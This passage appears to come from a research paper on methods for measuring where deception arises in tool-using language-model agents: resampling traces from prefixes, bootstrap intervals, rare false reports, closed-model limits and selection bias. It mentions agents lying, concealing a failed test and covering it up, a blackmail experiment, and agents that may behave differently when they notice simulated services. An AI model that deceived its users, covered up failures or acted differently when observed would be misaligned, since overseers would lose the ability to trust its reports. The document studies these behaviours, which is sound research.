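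The same rule can mislead someone looking for a sudden shift. If the chance of a false report is 0.02 at step 80 and 0.98 at step 105, almost all the resamples from each prefix will agree with one another, even though the shift lies between the two steps. The difference between neighbouring estimates is a better guide to where a shift occurs.

### Intervals that count traces

The margin of error has to reflect variation both between traces and among the outcomes sampled within each trace. Ko and colleagues used a two-level bootstrap for their comparison of success rates before and after a cliff token. They drew traces at random with replacement, then drew 64 outcomes with replacement from each selected trace, and computed the average. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. For a difference between two prefixes, the samples from both must stay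 grouped by trace, so that the calculation compares prefixes of the same trace.

Treating all continuations as independent draws makes the interval much too narrow. Four traces with 64 continuations each give 256 outcomes. If these were independent, the standard error for a proportion near one half would be 0.03. With the between-trace variation assumed above, it is 0.10.

Even the two-level bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are very few traces. With four, it understates the variation between traces by a quarter on average, and it does not account for how uncertain that variation is. Ko and colleagues found an average drop of 0.20 in one group of two mathematics traces from Gemma-3-4B, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.45. The bootstrap can only recombine those two traces, so the interval gives little idea of what a third would show. They gave no interval for groups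 with a single trace. This problem is more common in agent studies because each trace uses so much of the budget. If several traces come from the same task, the bootstrap should draw tasks before it draws traces.

### Outcomes that are too rare

At a prefix with a 1% chance of a false report, 300 continuations yield about three false reports. The 95% Wilson interval for three in 300 runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. The eight-prefix design has only 160 continuations in total, so if the probability were 1% at every prefix, it would have a one in five chance of producing no false reports.

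Detecting a change is even harder. A test with 80% power to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate needs about 2,300 continuations from each prefix. Starting from the middle of a 200-step trace, those continuations take about 230,000 tool calls per prefix. No realistic budget would cover more than a few prefixes.

A trace that has already ended in a rare lie is much easier to analyse, because its curve has to rise from near 0 to 1. A stretch of zeros followed by a high value is easy to recognise even with 20 continuations per prefix. But finding such traces takes many runs. If 1% of runs end in the lie, collecting 20 of them takes about 2,000 complete runs, or 400,000 tool calls, before any resampling begins.

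Researchers can raise the rate by changing the task, for example by adding pressure to succeed, but they then measure behavior in the changed task. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, had few real cases of concealment and equivocation. To train classifiers, it added dialogues that another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote from 12 scenario templates, including the tool replies. Such dialogues can help train a detector, but they are unsuitable as base traces because the model under study might never have written the lies they contain.

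### Closed models and hidden reasoning

Researchers who have a model's weights can cut its text at any token. Companies that sell access to a model may hide its reasoning or return only a summary, and may refuse to continue a partly written reply. Either restriction rules out cuts within a step. These restrictions vary between models and change over time, so it makes sense to test a short example on the exact model version before planning a study, and to save the provider's documentation from the day of the test.

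Researchers can often still cut a trace between steps, because the next request contains the history up to the latest tool reply. Liu and colleagues branched attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in this way. Agent studies can therefore include closed models, but researchers may only be able to tell which step a shift occurred in, not where within the step.

If the model can use hidden reasoning from earlier steps, the visible conversation is only part of h_k. The researcher can restore the full prefix only if the provider returns the hidden reasoning in a form that can be sent back. Otherwise, the continuations are sampled without that reasoning, and p_k describes how the model behaves without it.

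Closed access also rules out some ways of saving tokens. One method picks branching points by the model's uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues could test it only with Qwen3.8-27B, the only model in their setup that exposed token probabilities. Screening out nearly certain tokens also requires these probabilities.

### The traces that get left out

These limits mostly leave traces that are short, come from open models, use tools that a researcher can restore, and end in fairly common outcomes. The deception traces of Merrill and Srivastava fit this description. Each contains one piece of reasoning and one reply, and comes from a situation where the model sometimes lies. That study and the blackmail experiment can show how a model comes to deceive within a single reply, but not how a lie develops over hours of work with tools.

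In the missing traces, the probability of deception could rise in several stages, some of them caused by the environment. For example, an agent might leave out a small detail, fail a test 50 steps later and then cover up both. A literature based on single replies would contain no such cases, and readers might conclude from it that a decision to deceive usually happens in one sentence.

Excluding failed replays also removes long traces more often than short ones. If each replayed action has a 99.5% chance of working as before, a 50-action replay succeeds 78% of the time and a 200-action replay only 37%. Allowing three tries raises these figures to 99% and 75%. If deception is more common late in long tasks, the remaining sample will make it look rarer and earlier than it is.

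Traces with irreversible actions may be the most serious gap in what these studies can analyse. Sending a message, moving money and deleting a shared record are among the actions that matter most to someone worried about deceptive agents, and they are also the hardest to undo for resampling. A study can include these actions by replacing the real services with copies, but the agent may notice and behave better or worse than it would in real use.

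Researchers can measure part of this bias without drawing any continuations. They can compare the excluded traces with the included ones on length, tools used and outcome, which are already recorded for both. If 30% of the excluded traces end in a false report, compared with 10% of the included ones, then even very precise curves for the included traces describe the agent's less deceptive runs.
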